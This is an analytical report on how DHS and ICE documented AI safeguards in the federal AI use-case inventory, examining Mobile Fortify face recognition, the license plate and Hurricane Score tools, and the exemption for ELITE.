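An outsider would want similar figures for a tool that identifies people. But when asked whether it monitors Mobile Fortify for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes points out that the inventory gives no results from that monitoring and no performance rate. Under expected benefits, the entry cites greater "speed and efficiency" in identifying people but gives no number. ICE completed both fields, but neither answer helps a reader estimate how often the app identifies the wrong person.

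OMB is partly responsible for this. Agencies choose their answer to the monitoring question from a menu, so OMB probably wrote the wording of ICE's answer. But OMB does not forbid agencies from publishing more than the form requires. DHS could reasonably object to publishing details that would help people evade a tool, such as exactly what makes a vehicle look suspicious at the border. That objection is much weaker for an overall error rate, which would not help an individual avoid a match.

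Other countries require more than an inventory. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) calls France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 arguably the international gold standard. When the French government automates an administrative decision, it must tell the people affected, let them appeal to a human reviewer, and make the algorithm subject to public records requests. In 2025, Canada launched a register similar to the US inventory. Canada also requires a transparent process for scoring the risks and assessing the impact of automated systems that make administrative decisions.

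The French and Canadian rules would help someone whose visa application an algorithm had rejected. They might not help someone ICE located through ELITE, because the tool produces leads for officers and does not make an administrative decision. If the US copied these rules, it would still have to decide whether they cover tools that only inform an officer's decision.

### What changed after February

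GAO made its finding before the April 3 deadline for the minimum practices and before the mid-2026 update, so it could not assess whether DHS met the deadline or whether the later changes to the entries were accurate. FedScoop noted that the update came months after April 3, but that alone is weak evidence of a violation, because OMB set the deadline for the minimum practices and gave no date for updating the inventory. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that DHS "deserves credit" for revising the inventory instead of leaving it untouched for a year.

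EconoTimes published its article about ten hours after the Just Security analysis and did not quote a response from DHS. GAO's finding would be a good answer to any claim that the January form was incomplete. DHS could also say that it had no duty to publish error rates, since OMB does not ask for them.

That answer would not cover a separate requirement. On the better reading of M-25-21, DHS had to publish its reasons for exempting each tool (there were 46 exempted tools in January) by April 3. If it did not, and no law or government-wide policy prevented it, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford's charge is correct on that point, even though GAO found the required information in the January inventory.

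## Did DHS document its safeguards by the April 2026 deadline?

DHS has not publicly shown that it did. In January 2026, ICE was using several high-impact tools whose safeguards it had not finished, and DHS did not post an updated inventory until mid-July, more than three months after the April 3 deadline. By then DHS had filled in most of the missing answers, but agencies do not have to report on the inventory form when they put each safeguard in place. DHS may have finished the work on time and published it late, or ICE may have spent part of the spring using tools that OMB had told agencies to stop using.

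### What changed between January and July

FedScoop compared the two versions and found that DHS had "generally filled in" the safeguard answers for its high-impact tools. It did not count how many answers were complete, in progress or blank at either date, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

The January entries for four ICE tools list them all as deployed and high-impact, so ICE had to answer all nine safeguard questions for each. Only the Hurricane Score had a final answer to every question. In the *Mobile Fortify* entry, ICE marked every safeguard as in progress. It did the same for its license plate tool, according to Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). ICE also had not finished the main safeguards for its résumé screener.

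Reporters and advocates picked out these four tools as controversial, so they are not a fair sample. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted 32 active high-impact tools at CBP and ICE alone, and the safeguards for the others may have been better documented.

In the update, ICE reported that monitoring of Mobile Fortify was in place. It moved the license plate tool back to a pilot and retired the other two, including the only one of the four whose answers were already complete. After these changes, Mobile Fortify was the only one of the four still deployed as a high-impact tool that needed all seven minimum practices.

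DHS also changed the entries for a translation tool at ICE and a screening tool at TSA.

| Tool | January 2026 inventory | Mid-2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| ICE license plate tool | Deployed, high-impact; safeguards in progress | High-impact pilot; no safeguard answers |
| ICE résumé screener | Deployed, high-impact; main safeguards in progress | Retired |
| ICE Hurricane Score | Deployed, high-impact; all questions answered | Retired |
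| ICE translation tool | Pre-deployment, high-impact; no start date | Deployed, with a start date of June 2025 |
| TSA Answer Engine | Not classed as high-impact | Deployed and high-impact; appeals "not applicable" |

Critics gave DHS some credit for making these changes public. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at CDT, told FedScoop that other agencies could learn from DHS's attempt, because a lot happens in a year that the public should know about sooner. Without the update, readers in the autumn would still have thought that ICE was scoring people with the Hurricane Score and had not started using the translation tool.

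### Why the update has two dates

EconoTimes dates the update to June 12 and FedScoop dates it to mid-July, and both are probably right. The spreadsheet Froude links to on the DHS website has "26_0612" and "june-update" in its file name but sits in a folder labeled "2026-07". Websites often sort uploads into folders by month, so DHS seems to have finished the file on June 12 and uploaded it in July. *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026) also places the update in July.

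The file's contents fit this explanation. They include TSA's Answer Engine, which went live on June 11, one day before the date in the file name, so DHS was apparently still adding information until just before that date.

DHS does not appear to have explained why it took a month to publish the finished spreadsheet, though internal clearance is one possible reason. If nobody edited the file after June 12, its answers describe DHS's safeguards as they stood ten weeks after the deadline. The public could not read those answers until more than 14 weeks after the deadline.

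### Were 80 percent of the answers missing in January?

Hendrix (2026) reported in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* that the risk management fields in the January inventory "appear to be more than 80% empty across all records". That figure includes every tool for which OMB does not require the answers, so it does not show how many required answers are missing.

Hendrix counted 238 entries in the inventory. DHS classed 55 as high-impact, 134 as not high-impact, and 49 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. OMB did not require safeguard answers for the last two groups, which made up 183 entries (77%). Among active tools alone, 154 of 205 (75%) were not high-impact. DHS could therefore have left about three-quarters of the safeguard fields blank without breaking any rule.

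The rest of the 80% can also be explained by OMB's rule, which requires the answers only for high-impact tools that are fully deployed. Passing 80% of the 238 entries would take eight more blank entries than the 183. Four are probably retired tools, because Hendrix counted 55 high-impact entries in total while FedScoop counted 51 active ones. Two more are a Coast Guard pilot and ICE's translation tool, which DHS listed as high-impact but not yet deployed. The last two could be other high-impact tools in a pilot or in development. DHS very likely has at least two, as FedScoop described its high-impact tools as being in various stages of deployment.

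Hendrix also included a field for justifications, which is not one of OMB's nine safeguard questions. DHS seems to use this field mainly to explain why it exempted a tool. If DHS had filled it in for all 49 exempted tools and no others, the field would still have been blank in 79% of entries.

The 80% figure is probably accurate, but it is not evidence of a violation. It could also make DHS look better than it should, because a field marked "in progress" counts as filled in. ICE's Mobile Fortify entry would count as fully completed by this measure, although ICE had finished none of the tool's safeguards. A fairer test would count how many safeguards were finished for deployed, high-impact tools only.

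Even that test would depend on DHS reporting each tool's stage correctly. In January, ICE listed its "Real-Time Language Translation Services", developed with Microsoft Azure, as pre-deployment, which allowed it to leave the safeguard questions blank. The update lists the tool as deployed since June 2025. If that date is right, the January entry was wrong, and ICE should have answered the questions then. Officers use the tool in immigration interviews, where a mistranslation could make an officer misunderstand what a person said.

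Bowman told FedScoop that the new entry was "what a good disclosure looks like" because ICE named the vendor and described the risks and how it reduces them. But he also said that ICE, "intentionally or not", had hidden a high-impact tool for a year. Both judgments seem fair. ICE itself corrected the entry, but until then nobody reading the inventory could have known that the answers were missing.

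The update still listed STELLA, an ICE platform for building and testing AI tools, as pre-deployment, although remarks by ICE's chief information officer in January had suggested that it was already in use. In September, Wilkinson reported that ICE, in answer to a public records request, said it was still deciding on the platform's architecture and models, which supports the pre-deployment label.

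### Is ICE's license plate tool really a pilot?

ICE's "License Plate Capture and Analysis" tool scans license plates to help investigators find vehicle movements and patterns they might otherwise miss. DHS said the tool became operational in September 2025. In January, according to MeriTalk, the impact assessment and independent review were still under way, and ICE was working on operator training but had not developed a fail-safe.

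ICE then moved the tool back to pilot status without giving a reason and deleted all of the safeguard answers, which the inventory form allows for a pilot. Bowman admitted that the old answers had been "thin", but they were the only public sign that ICE was working on the safeguards.

Whether the tool qualifies for the pilot exemption is a harder question. OMB's four conditions give mixed results:

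- **Limited scale and duration.** ICE had been using the tool for about nine months by the date of the update. That is not too long for a pilot, but ICE gave no public end date or limit on the number of users.
- **Certification by the chief AI officer.** DHS may have this on file.
- **A chance to opt in or out, when possible.** This is unlikely to apply, since drivers can hardly opt out of a scan that they do not know about.
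- **Minimum practices where practicable.** In January, ICE said it was working on all of the safeguards, so it presumably thought they were practicable. Calling the tool a pilot does not end the duty to finish them.

The fourth condition is the most difficult for ICE. It could be exempt from the April deadline and still have to train its officers and complete the impact assessment. The deleted answers suggest that ICE either stopped this work or continued it without telling the public.

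The scale of the tool is also uncertain. 404 Media's *This App Lets ICE Track Vehicles and Owners Across the Country* describes an app that ICE recently demonstrated to its staff. An officer scans a plate, which adds it to a database of billions of records, and sees where else the vehicle has been. ICE can combine the results with marriage, voter and ownership records, and the app can predict where a car may go. Nothing published shows that this is the tool in the inventory. If it is, even a pilot would be large in one sense, because each search would draw on the movements of drivers across the country, though ICE might argue that the pilot is limited because only a few officers have access.

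The change may have an innocent explanation. ICE may have mislabeled a pilot as deployed in January, or it may have cut back its use of the tool because the safeguards were not ready. Cutting back to a real test would be a legitimate response to the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs either returned to pre-deployment or retired four of its high-impact tools. That was a stricter course, because ICE can keep using a pilot in the field.

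If ICE changed only the label, it avoided the deadline without meeting any of the requirements. Without an explanation for the change, this can't be ruled out. ICE could resolve most of the doubts by publishing how many officers use the tool, when the pilot ends, and when the chief AI officer certified it.

### Why did TSA mark appeals as "not applicable"?

Answer Engine, a TSA screening tool, was the only use case that DHS raised to high-impact in the update. DHS gave no reason for the change but described the tool's safeguards. Bowman told FedScoop that this was "one place where the inventory got more honest".

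FedScoop noted that the tool went live on June 11, months after OMB's April 3 deadline. This is not a violation, because a tool launched after the deadline needs its safeguards before it goes into use. The date in the file name suggests that TSA had answered the questions within a day of the launch. TSA's handling of the tool is much closer to what OMB wants than ICE's handling of its résumé screener.

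The weak point is the appeal process, which DHS marked as not applicable. Bowman objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel. OMB requires an appeal process only "when appropriate", so DHS has some discretion. But its answer fits poorly with the tool's new classification, which implies that TSA relies on the tool's output for important decisions. Travelers would have something to appeal if those decisions concern them individually.

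DHS might reply that Answer Engine affects public safety in general rather than particular people. OMB's definition of high-impact AI covers that kind of effect too, and there might then be no individual decision to review. DHS would need to say so, because FedScoop's account of the entry doesn't explain which effect made the tool high-impact. An existing complaints process for travelers might also be enough, since OMB lets agencies adapt one, but then DHS should have answered that an appeal process exists.

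### Why did ICE retire the Hurricane Score?

ICE used the Hurricane Score for people in its Alternatives to Detention program, who live in the community under supervision while their immigration cases continue. According to DHS's January *Hurricane Score* entry, an analyst or officer entered what ICE knew about a person, including their actions in the program. A statistical model, which ICE had trained on closed cases from the same program, compared this information with the patterns of people who had absconded and gave a score from one to five, with five meaning the highest risk. The model's inputs included age and sex. Officers could consider the score when deciding whether to tighten or loosen supervision, for instance by changing the technology used to monitor the person.

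ICE developed the tool in-house and began using it in February 2019, during Trump's first term, though Hendrix describes it as a product of the Biden administration.

Of the four ICE tools, only the Hurricane Score had no unfinished safeguards in January. ICE reported that it had tested the tool, completed an impact assessment, set up monitoring and trained its officers. The department's chief AI officer had done the independent review. ICE acknowledged that false positives could lead to stricter conditions for someone who posed little risk, and said it reduced this danger by treating the score as one of many factors.

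Two of the answers were less reassuring. ICE marked a fail-safe as not applicable, and for appeals it chose a menu option stating that "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" ruled them out. ICE did not have to say which of these reasons applied. A law forbidding appeals would leave ICE no choice, but an operational limitation might only mean a shortage of staff. Someone whose supervision became stricter because of a high score seems to have a good case for asking a second officer to look at the file.

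ICE had answered every question, so missing paperwork does not explain why it retired the tool after seven years. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, told FedScoop she guessed that it "didn't actually help them in the way that they intended". She added that similar models, which predict behavior partly from demographic data, had caused major controversies in other countries. Her guess is plausible, but the inventory contains no accuracy figures to check it against. The public never learned how many people with a score of five absconded, or how many with a score of one did.

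### Did the deadline end ICE's résumé screening?

The deadline is a more plausible reason for the end of ICE's résumé screener. ICE had to finish the tool's safeguards by April 3 or stop using it. If ICE stopped by then, the rule worked as intended, but if it kept scoring applicants into May or June without the safeguards, it broke the rule. The update lists the tool only as "retired", and FedScoop's account doesn't give the date ICE stopped using it, so neither source shows which happened.

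A scandal over ICE hiring may also have played a part. Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training*, which summarizes an NBC News investigation, describes an AI tool that was supposed to identify recruits with law enforcement experience. It flagged anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. ICE then put these recruits in a shorter training program meant for experienced police, so they missed an eight-week in-person course that covered immigration law and gun handling. Officials did not know how many had gone on to make arrests.

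FedScoop found it unclear whether the tool NBC described was the one in the inventory, but they were probably two different tools, unless ICE reported the wrong start date. When NBC published its report, before the end of January, some of the recruits had already finished training and reached field offices, so a tool that ICE first used that month is unlikely to have sorted them. The sorting mistake also looks more like the result of simple keyword matching than of GPT-4, the language model behind the screener in the inventory.

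If ICE had tested the tool before deployment on a few dozen résumés from people whose careers it already knew, including some compliance officers, it would probably have found the error before any recruit missed a firearms lesson.

### What happened between April and July?

After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies what they had done to comply. DHS did not respond and had not posted an updated inventory. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted one either.

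A partial government shutdown had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days, covering much of the time between the January inventory and the deadline. Darrell West of Brookings rejected this excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. The shutdown is a reasonable explanation for a late spreadsheet, but a poor one for continuing to use a tool without safeguards, since OMB gave agencies the option to stop using it.

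The late update does not show whether DHS met the deadline. Most of the required documentation is internal, so ICE could have signed the last impact assessment on April 2 without announcing it. A "yes" in the June file could equally describe a safeguard that ICE completed in March or one that it completed in June, after using the tool unlawfully for two months. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that there should be "pretty big questions" about this period.

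For Mobile Fortify, at least, there is reason to doubt that all the safeguards were ready in time. By late January, ICE had used the app for eight months without completing any of them. Meeting the deadline meant completing them all in the next nine weeks, partly during a shutdown. That is possible, especially if much of the work was nearly done, but ICE would have had to work much faster than before.

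A waiver could have let ICE keep using a tool without some of the safeguards, but DHS would have had to publish a summary of it by April 3. FedScoop's survey named the Department of Energy as one of the few agencies with a waiver in use and mentioned none at DHS.

DHS could easily establish from its own files whether it met the deadline. An official has to sign each impact assessment, so the signed copies should show which tools had completed assessments by April 3. DHS could publish the signing dates without revealing anything about how the tools work. It would also have to say when ICE stopped using the résumé screener and when it cut back its use of the license plate tool.

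## What does the inventory say about ICE's face recognition app?

ICE lists Mobile Fortify as a deployed, high-impact tool, so the agency must complete all seven minimum practices for it. In January 2026, eight months after officers began using the app, ICE had yet to finish at least six of them. In the mid-2026 update, ICE reported that its monitoring was sufficient, but the entry contains no figure for how often the app names the wrong person.

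ICE classified the app, Mobile Fortify, as high-impact. Froude's claim that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools this way is therefore too broad, since Mobile Fortify is one of the best known of them.

### How a scan works

CBP developed the app, and ICE officers use it on government phones. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025) quotes a leaked email in which ICE told its deportation officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know".

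The CBP and ICE privacy offices described the process in February 2025 in a privacy threshold analysis, a form that DHS uses to decide whether a new system needs a fuller privacy review. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* sets out the steps:

1. An officer photographs a person's face. The app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, the CBP system that checks travelers' faces at airports and borders.
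2. If that search finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints with the phone's camera. The app compares them with the records in DHS's central biometric database.
3. If either search finds a match, the phone shows details such as the person's name, date of birth, immigration file number, family relationships, and possible citizenship or visa overstay.
4. CBP keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, along with the location of the scan. It does so even if there was no match, and even if the person is a US citizen.

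An officer can also photograph an identity document. *Mobile Fortify*, an explainer by the advocacy group Just Futures Law, notes that the app uses character recognition as well as face and fingerprint matching. The Japanese company NEC supplies the face recognition technology. DHS first confirmed this in the January inventory. Three months earlier, it had told reporters that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", so the inventory did make the department more open on this point.

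ICE says it uses the app because officers in the field often have little information about a person and have to consult several separate systems. DHS told reporters that the app is a lawful tool that helps officers verify identity and legal status, according to The Korea Daily's *ICE Uses Facial Recognition on the Streets as Immigration Enforcement Intensifies*. DHS also said the app operates under formal privacy oversight, with strict limits on who can see the data, how they use it and how long DHS keeps it.

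The benefit is plausible, since a correct match could clear someone in seconds who might otherwise wait in custody while officers checked their identity. But officers can also check many more people at that speed, and DHS has published no figures on how often a scan leads to a release or an arrest. The claim of strict limits on retention is hard to reconcile with keeping a citizen's photograph for 15 years after a search that found nothing.

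### Why some matches are wrong

Face recognition software converts photographs of faces into sets of numbers and calculates how similar two sets are. If the similarity score is above a chosen threshold, the software reports a match. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones.

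The risk of a false match also grows with the number of photographs the software searches. When a traveler presents a passport, a system can compare the traveler's face with just one photograph. An officer who scans a stranger has to search a whole database, where every photograph of someone else is another chance for a false match.

404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* puts Mobile Fortify's database at 200 million images, based on the app's user manuals. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026) puts it at 1.2 billion, based on federal records. The two figures probably count different things, since one person can have several photographs and a scan may not search every image the government holds.

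Suppose, for illustration, that the software would wrongly match two strangers once in every ten billion comparisons. If the person is not in the database, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the error rate for one comparison and N is the number of photographs. With photographs of 300 airline passengers, about one search in 33 million would produce a false match. The chance rises to 2% with 200 million photographs and 11% with 1.2 billion. Real systems don't follow the formula exactly, partly because engineers can raise the match threshold for a larger database, but the risk still grows with size. It could grow further at DHS, because the department wants a single system to search biometric records across its agencies, according to a February 2026 WIRED report cited by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

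Photograph quality also affects the software's accuracy. Travelers at an airport stand still and face a fixed camera in good light, while a person on the street may be moving, looking away or standing in shadow. A poor photograph often makes the software miss the right record, but it can also cause false matches because it hides details that distinguish similar faces.

Mobile Fortify is less likely to catch the more dangerous of these two errors, returning the wrong person. In the sequence described in the privacy analysis, the officer can go on to fingerprints only when the face search finds nothing. This provides a second check when the software misses the right record, but not when it returns the wrong person.

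### ICE's answers, practice by practice

The table lists ICE's January answers, as FedScoop and MeriTalk reported them, and gives examples of what each practice could involve for this app. The examples are only illustrative because OMB leaves the details to agencies.

| Practice | ICE's status in January 2026 | What it could involve |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | In progress | Scanning people of known identity in street conditions and counting wrong names |
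| Impact assessment | In progress, as was the independent review; potential impacts not yet identified | Working out what happens to someone after a false match |
| Monitoring | In progress | Comparing matches with identities that officers confirm later |
| Operator training | In progress | Teaching officers when to distrust a match |
| Oversight and fail-safe | No fail-safe yet | Requiring a fingerprint check before an arrest that relies on a face match |
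| Appeal | No process yet | Letting a detained person have someone check other records quickly |
| Feedback | Neither outlet gives a status | Asking officers and the public about errors |

The blank on potential impacts is hard to excuse because by January ICE had at least two lists of them to start from, even if it disagreed with the critics who wrote them. In September 2025, nine Democratic senators warned ICE in a letter that face recognition technology is often inaccurate, particularly for people of color, and threatens privacy and free speech. In November, EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) warned that ICE might be using the app to identify protesters.

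Only the monitoring answer is known to have changed by the mid-2026 update, since FedScoop's review of the new answers did not mention Mobile Fortify by name. ICE now says that "sufficient" protocols exist, which would be more convincing if it explained how they detect false matches. An officer may never learn that a match was false after releasing someone, and may learn it after detaining someone only if that person can prove who they are. ICE could therefore record very few errors either because the app is accurate or because nobody checks for them.

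OMB also requires agencies to monitor AI systems for changes in their data and in the context of their use. For ICE's app, a larger database could raise the false match rate, and new groups of users may rely on the app in ways that ICE did not expect. OMB tells agencies to make this evaluation transparent "where possible", which does not clearly require them to publish the results.

### Who has to test a model that CBP runs and ICE uses?

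Lawmakers had asked ICE whether anyone tested the app before officers used it. In its January entry, ICE responded that it does not own the AI models behind the app and "did not train, test, or evaluate" them. ICE kept that position in the mid-2026 update, according to EconoTimes.

The statement is probably accurate, because the matching happens on CBP's systems. It also doesn't rule out that CBP or NEC tested the models. But it doesn't show whether DHS met the requirement, because OMB tells agencies that lack access to a model to test it from outside, by querying it themselves or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results.

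ICE could easily run its own tests of the system without access to NEC's code. It could photograph volunteers with its own phones, outdoors and at different angles, including some people who are not in the database. If 300 scans of people not in the database produced no false match, ICE could be about 95% confident that the false match rate in those conditions was below 1%. A larger test could detect rarer errors or compare error rates between groups of people.

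ICE's best defense is that the duty to test falls on DHS as a whole. OMB takes its definition of "agency" from a statute that covers executive departments, and ICE and CBP are both part of DHS. On that reading, CBP could do the testing for both, and it would be wasteful for ICE to repeat it. DHS would still need to show that CBP's tests cover the way ICE uses the app, because OMB wants testing to reflect "expected real-world outcomes".

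Tests at airports would not be enough. OMB counts a major change in an AI system's context, scope or purpose as a "significant modification" if it alters the system's impact so much that earlier evaluations become misleading. Moving face matching from a border checkpoint to a street stop changes the quality of the photographs, the people photographed and the consequences of an error. OMB requires impact assessments to provide for reassessment after such changes. DHS has to test the app in conditions like those ICE officers face, whichever component runs the tests.

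CBP's own entry for Mobile Fortify is the first place to look for that testing. Like ICE, CBP classed the app as high-impact and reported using it since May 2025, so it had to answer the same safeguard questions. FedScoop attributed every unfinished safeguard it described to ICE, so it is unclear whether CBP was further ahead. Even if it was, CBP's safeguards could not replace all of ICE's, because CBP can measure the accuracy of its matching system, but ICE has to train its own officers and decide what they may do after a match.

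DHS appears to have the means to measure accuracy. Biometric Update found several other CBP entries for services that evaluate or refine identity matching with operational data. If these services produce error rates for Mobile Fortify, DHS could publish the rates in CBP's or ICE's entry for the app. If the services cover only travelers at ports of entry, the gap in testing remains.

### Use in the field and a documented error

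Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that ICE had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. That would be over 400 scans a day since May 2025. Even one false match in every thousand scans would affect about 100 people. Bloomberg reported that agents had used the technology while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

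The best-documented error happened in Oregon in 2025. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a CBP official's testimony about a woman officers detained during an immigration raid. The app returned two different names for her, both wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353* lists the case only as reported, so the official's testimony remains the main evidence.

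This is strong evidence that false matches happen in real operations, especially as it comes from an official of the agency that built the app, but it doesn't show how common they are. It also shows why monitoring matters. Two conflicting names for one woman should have been an obvious warning to the officers, but a single wrong name would have given them no such clue. ICE said its monitoring protocols were still unfinished the following January.

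A false match does more harm the more officers trust it. According to 404 Media, ICE told lawmakers that a match is a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. This goes much further than DHS's public description of the app as a tool that helps verify identity. If officers trust a match over a birth certificate, a citizen with a valid one could remain in custody because the app matched them to another person's record.

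It also conflicts with a DHS policy that EPIC quotes, which bars officers from using face recognition as the "sole basis" for law enforcement or civil enforcement actions. EPIC calls this the most recent known policy, but it may no longer apply. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED reported in February 2026 that DHS had removed department-wide limits on face recognition before approving the app. DHS could clarify this by publishing its current rule on what an officer must check after a match.

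DHS is also extending the technology to local police. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports on a DHS document outlining the plan for the "ICE Task Force Module", which CBP developed for local officers who help enforce immigration law. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that the module is believed to be Mobile Fortify. More than 1,000 local agencies could eventually receive it. ICE would then depend on local officers to complete its training, recognize false matches and report them.

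### The missing privacy assessment

In the February 2025 threshold analysis, the CBP and ICE privacy officers concluded that Mobile Fortify is "privacy sensitive and requires a Privacy Impact Assessment". They also called for a System of Records Notice, which tells the public what personal records an agency keeps and how it uses them. According to Biometric Update, ICE published neither specifically for the app. It relied instead on a May 2019 privacy assessment for its Enforcement Integrated Database, which holds arrest and deportation records.

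The 2019 assessment does not seem to cover the most sensitive part of the app's use. Biometric Update points out that it covers biometrics only for people already known to ICE. ICE had told its officers to use the app on people they could not identify, and CBP adds new records even when the search finds no match. ICE's argument would be reasonable if the app only gave officers a faster way to search records about people they already knew.

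A privacy impact assessment is separate from the AI impact assessment that OMB requires. The first covers how an agency collects, uses and shares personal information, while the second must also cover how well the AI works and whom its errors affect. The two overlap, and OMB says the AI assessment should refer to any relevant privacy assessment. ICE could complete the AI assessment without publishing a new privacy assessment, but the public would then have no document in which ICE explains why it needs to keep failed searches for 15 years.

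The practices described in the privacy analysis also weaken any appeal process. ICE gives people no chance to decline a scan, and officers give no privacy notice when they take the photograph. Someone the app misidentifies may know only that an officer pointed a phone at them. To challenge the result, they would first have to find out that the app had returned somebody else's record.

### Lawsuits and pressure from Congress

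The main lawsuit over the app is *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, which Illinois and Chicago filed on January 12, 2026. Mobile Fortify is only one part of the suit, which covers DHS's whole enforcement campaign around Chicago. CBP introduced face matching at ports of entry after years of pilots, rulemaking and privacy review, with limits on retention and a way for citizens to opt out. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*, the plaintiffs argue that DHS abandoned those protections when it took the technology to city streets. They also claim that the scans violate Illinois's biometric privacy law and exceed the powers Congress gave DHS.

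In March, DHS asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Sara Ellis scheduled a ruling on that request for July 30, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). The record, last updated on November 1, lists the case as ongoing. A ruling for Illinois and Chicago could restrict the scans without deciding whether DHS followed OMB's rules on AI.

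In Congress, opposition has come mainly from Democrats. The nine senators who wrote to ICE in September 2025 urged it to stop using the app. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* calls the app "unproven" and claims that ICE deployed it in beta, before developers had finished testing it. The fact sheet is partisan, but ICE's January entry supports its point about unfinished testing. Democratic senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine asked DHS's inspector general to investigate the department's technology purchases. ICE was still using the app as of the mid-2026 update.

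A November 2026 ruling against a local police detective may matter for ICE's claim that a match is definitive. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed he had not been at the bank. Federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime.

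The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and many immigration arrests are civil rather than criminal. But someone ICE arrested because of a false match could make a similar argument, particularly if officers had ignored a birth certificate showing the match was wrong.

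## Why are some tools presumed high-impact exempt from the safeguards?

DHS says these tools are exempt because their output only supports officers' decisions. OMB allows exemptions when AI output is not "a principal basis" for an action that affects rights or safety. By January 2026, DHS had exempted 46 of its roughly 205 active use cases, including ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE find people to arrest. DHS's reasoning is sound if ELITE's AI only copies addresses from documents that officers then read themselves, but it is much weaker if AI also helps ICE choose which neighborhoods to visit, as reporting on the tool suggests.

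### How DHS uses the exemption

In January, DHS had almost as many exempt tools as high-impact ones, and many of the exempt tools belonged to CBP and ICE. FedScoop found that DHS gave much the same reason for most of the exemptions, saying that the technology supports a decision but isn't a principal basis for it.

Varoon Mathur, a former senior adviser on AI at OMB, told FedScoop that DHS's classifications were "jarring to see". Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called OMB's definition of high-impact AI "a pretty high definitional bar". The number of exemptions doesn't prove that DHS abused the process, because OMB's presumed high-impact categories are broad. "Digital forensic techniques", for example, could cover a program that sorts the files on a seized phone by date as well as one that identifies suspects from them.

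DHS also discloses more about its exemptions than OMB's form requires, because it usually publishes its reasons in the inventory.

### What ELITE does

ELITE stands for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. According to the *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* entry, ICE has used it since June 7, 2025 to extract addresses from the text of criminal records and warrants. Commercially available language models find the address in a document, and ELITE puts it into a standard format, which DHS calls normalizing. For instance, it might split "rear apt., 212 W. Oak" into separate fields for street, number and unit. ELITE then adds the address to a lead on a person. Officers decide which leads are worth pursuing and share them with other offices.

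Journalists have described a more powerful tool. 404 Media's *ELITE*, based partly on internal ICE material, reported that the tool maps people ICE might deport, provides a dossier on each and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, among other sources. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that this department includes Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes. Officers can also draw a boundary on the map to see several potential targets inside it, according to Biometric Update's *Data quotas and biometric surveillance are reshaping US immigration enforcement*. 404 Media later published a version of the tool's user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

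The best evidence of how ICE uses the map is an ICE official's testimony in an Oregon court case, reported by 404 Media and quoted in *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026). The official said officers would go to "a more dense population" rather than to a house with one pin and a 10 percent likelihood that the person lived there. Skinner also quotes a warning from Palantir that ELITE is "not for mass prioritization of locations". If both quotations are accurate, ICE has used the tool in a way its maker advised against.

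When ELITE shows many people close together, address data too weak to justify a visit to one house can make a whole block look worth visiting. Suppose it shows ten people on one block, each with a 10% chance of living at the listed address. If those chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten lives at the address listed for them. But officers who knocked on all ten doors would, on average, reach nine homes where the person they wanted did not live.

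### Does DHS's reason cover the whole tool?

DHS says it exempted ELITE because the tool's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", officers review and validate them, and enforcement decisions are based on a full investigation in which people check the source of each output.

DHS's first reason doesn't match the rest of its entry, which describes the outputs as "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses". A lead on a named person is more than an address. The entry also leaves out the map and the confidence score.

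DHS may have a legitimate reason for leaving out the score and the map. Palantir might calculate the score with a fixed rule written by people, such as one that gives more points to a recent address than to an old one. OMB does not count such software as AI, so the score and the map would fall outside the rules however much ICE relied on them, and DHS's entry would cover all the AI in the tool. But if a model that learned from data calculates the score, DHS has left out the AI output most likely to affect where officers go, and DHS's statement that the outputs are limited to address data is wrong.

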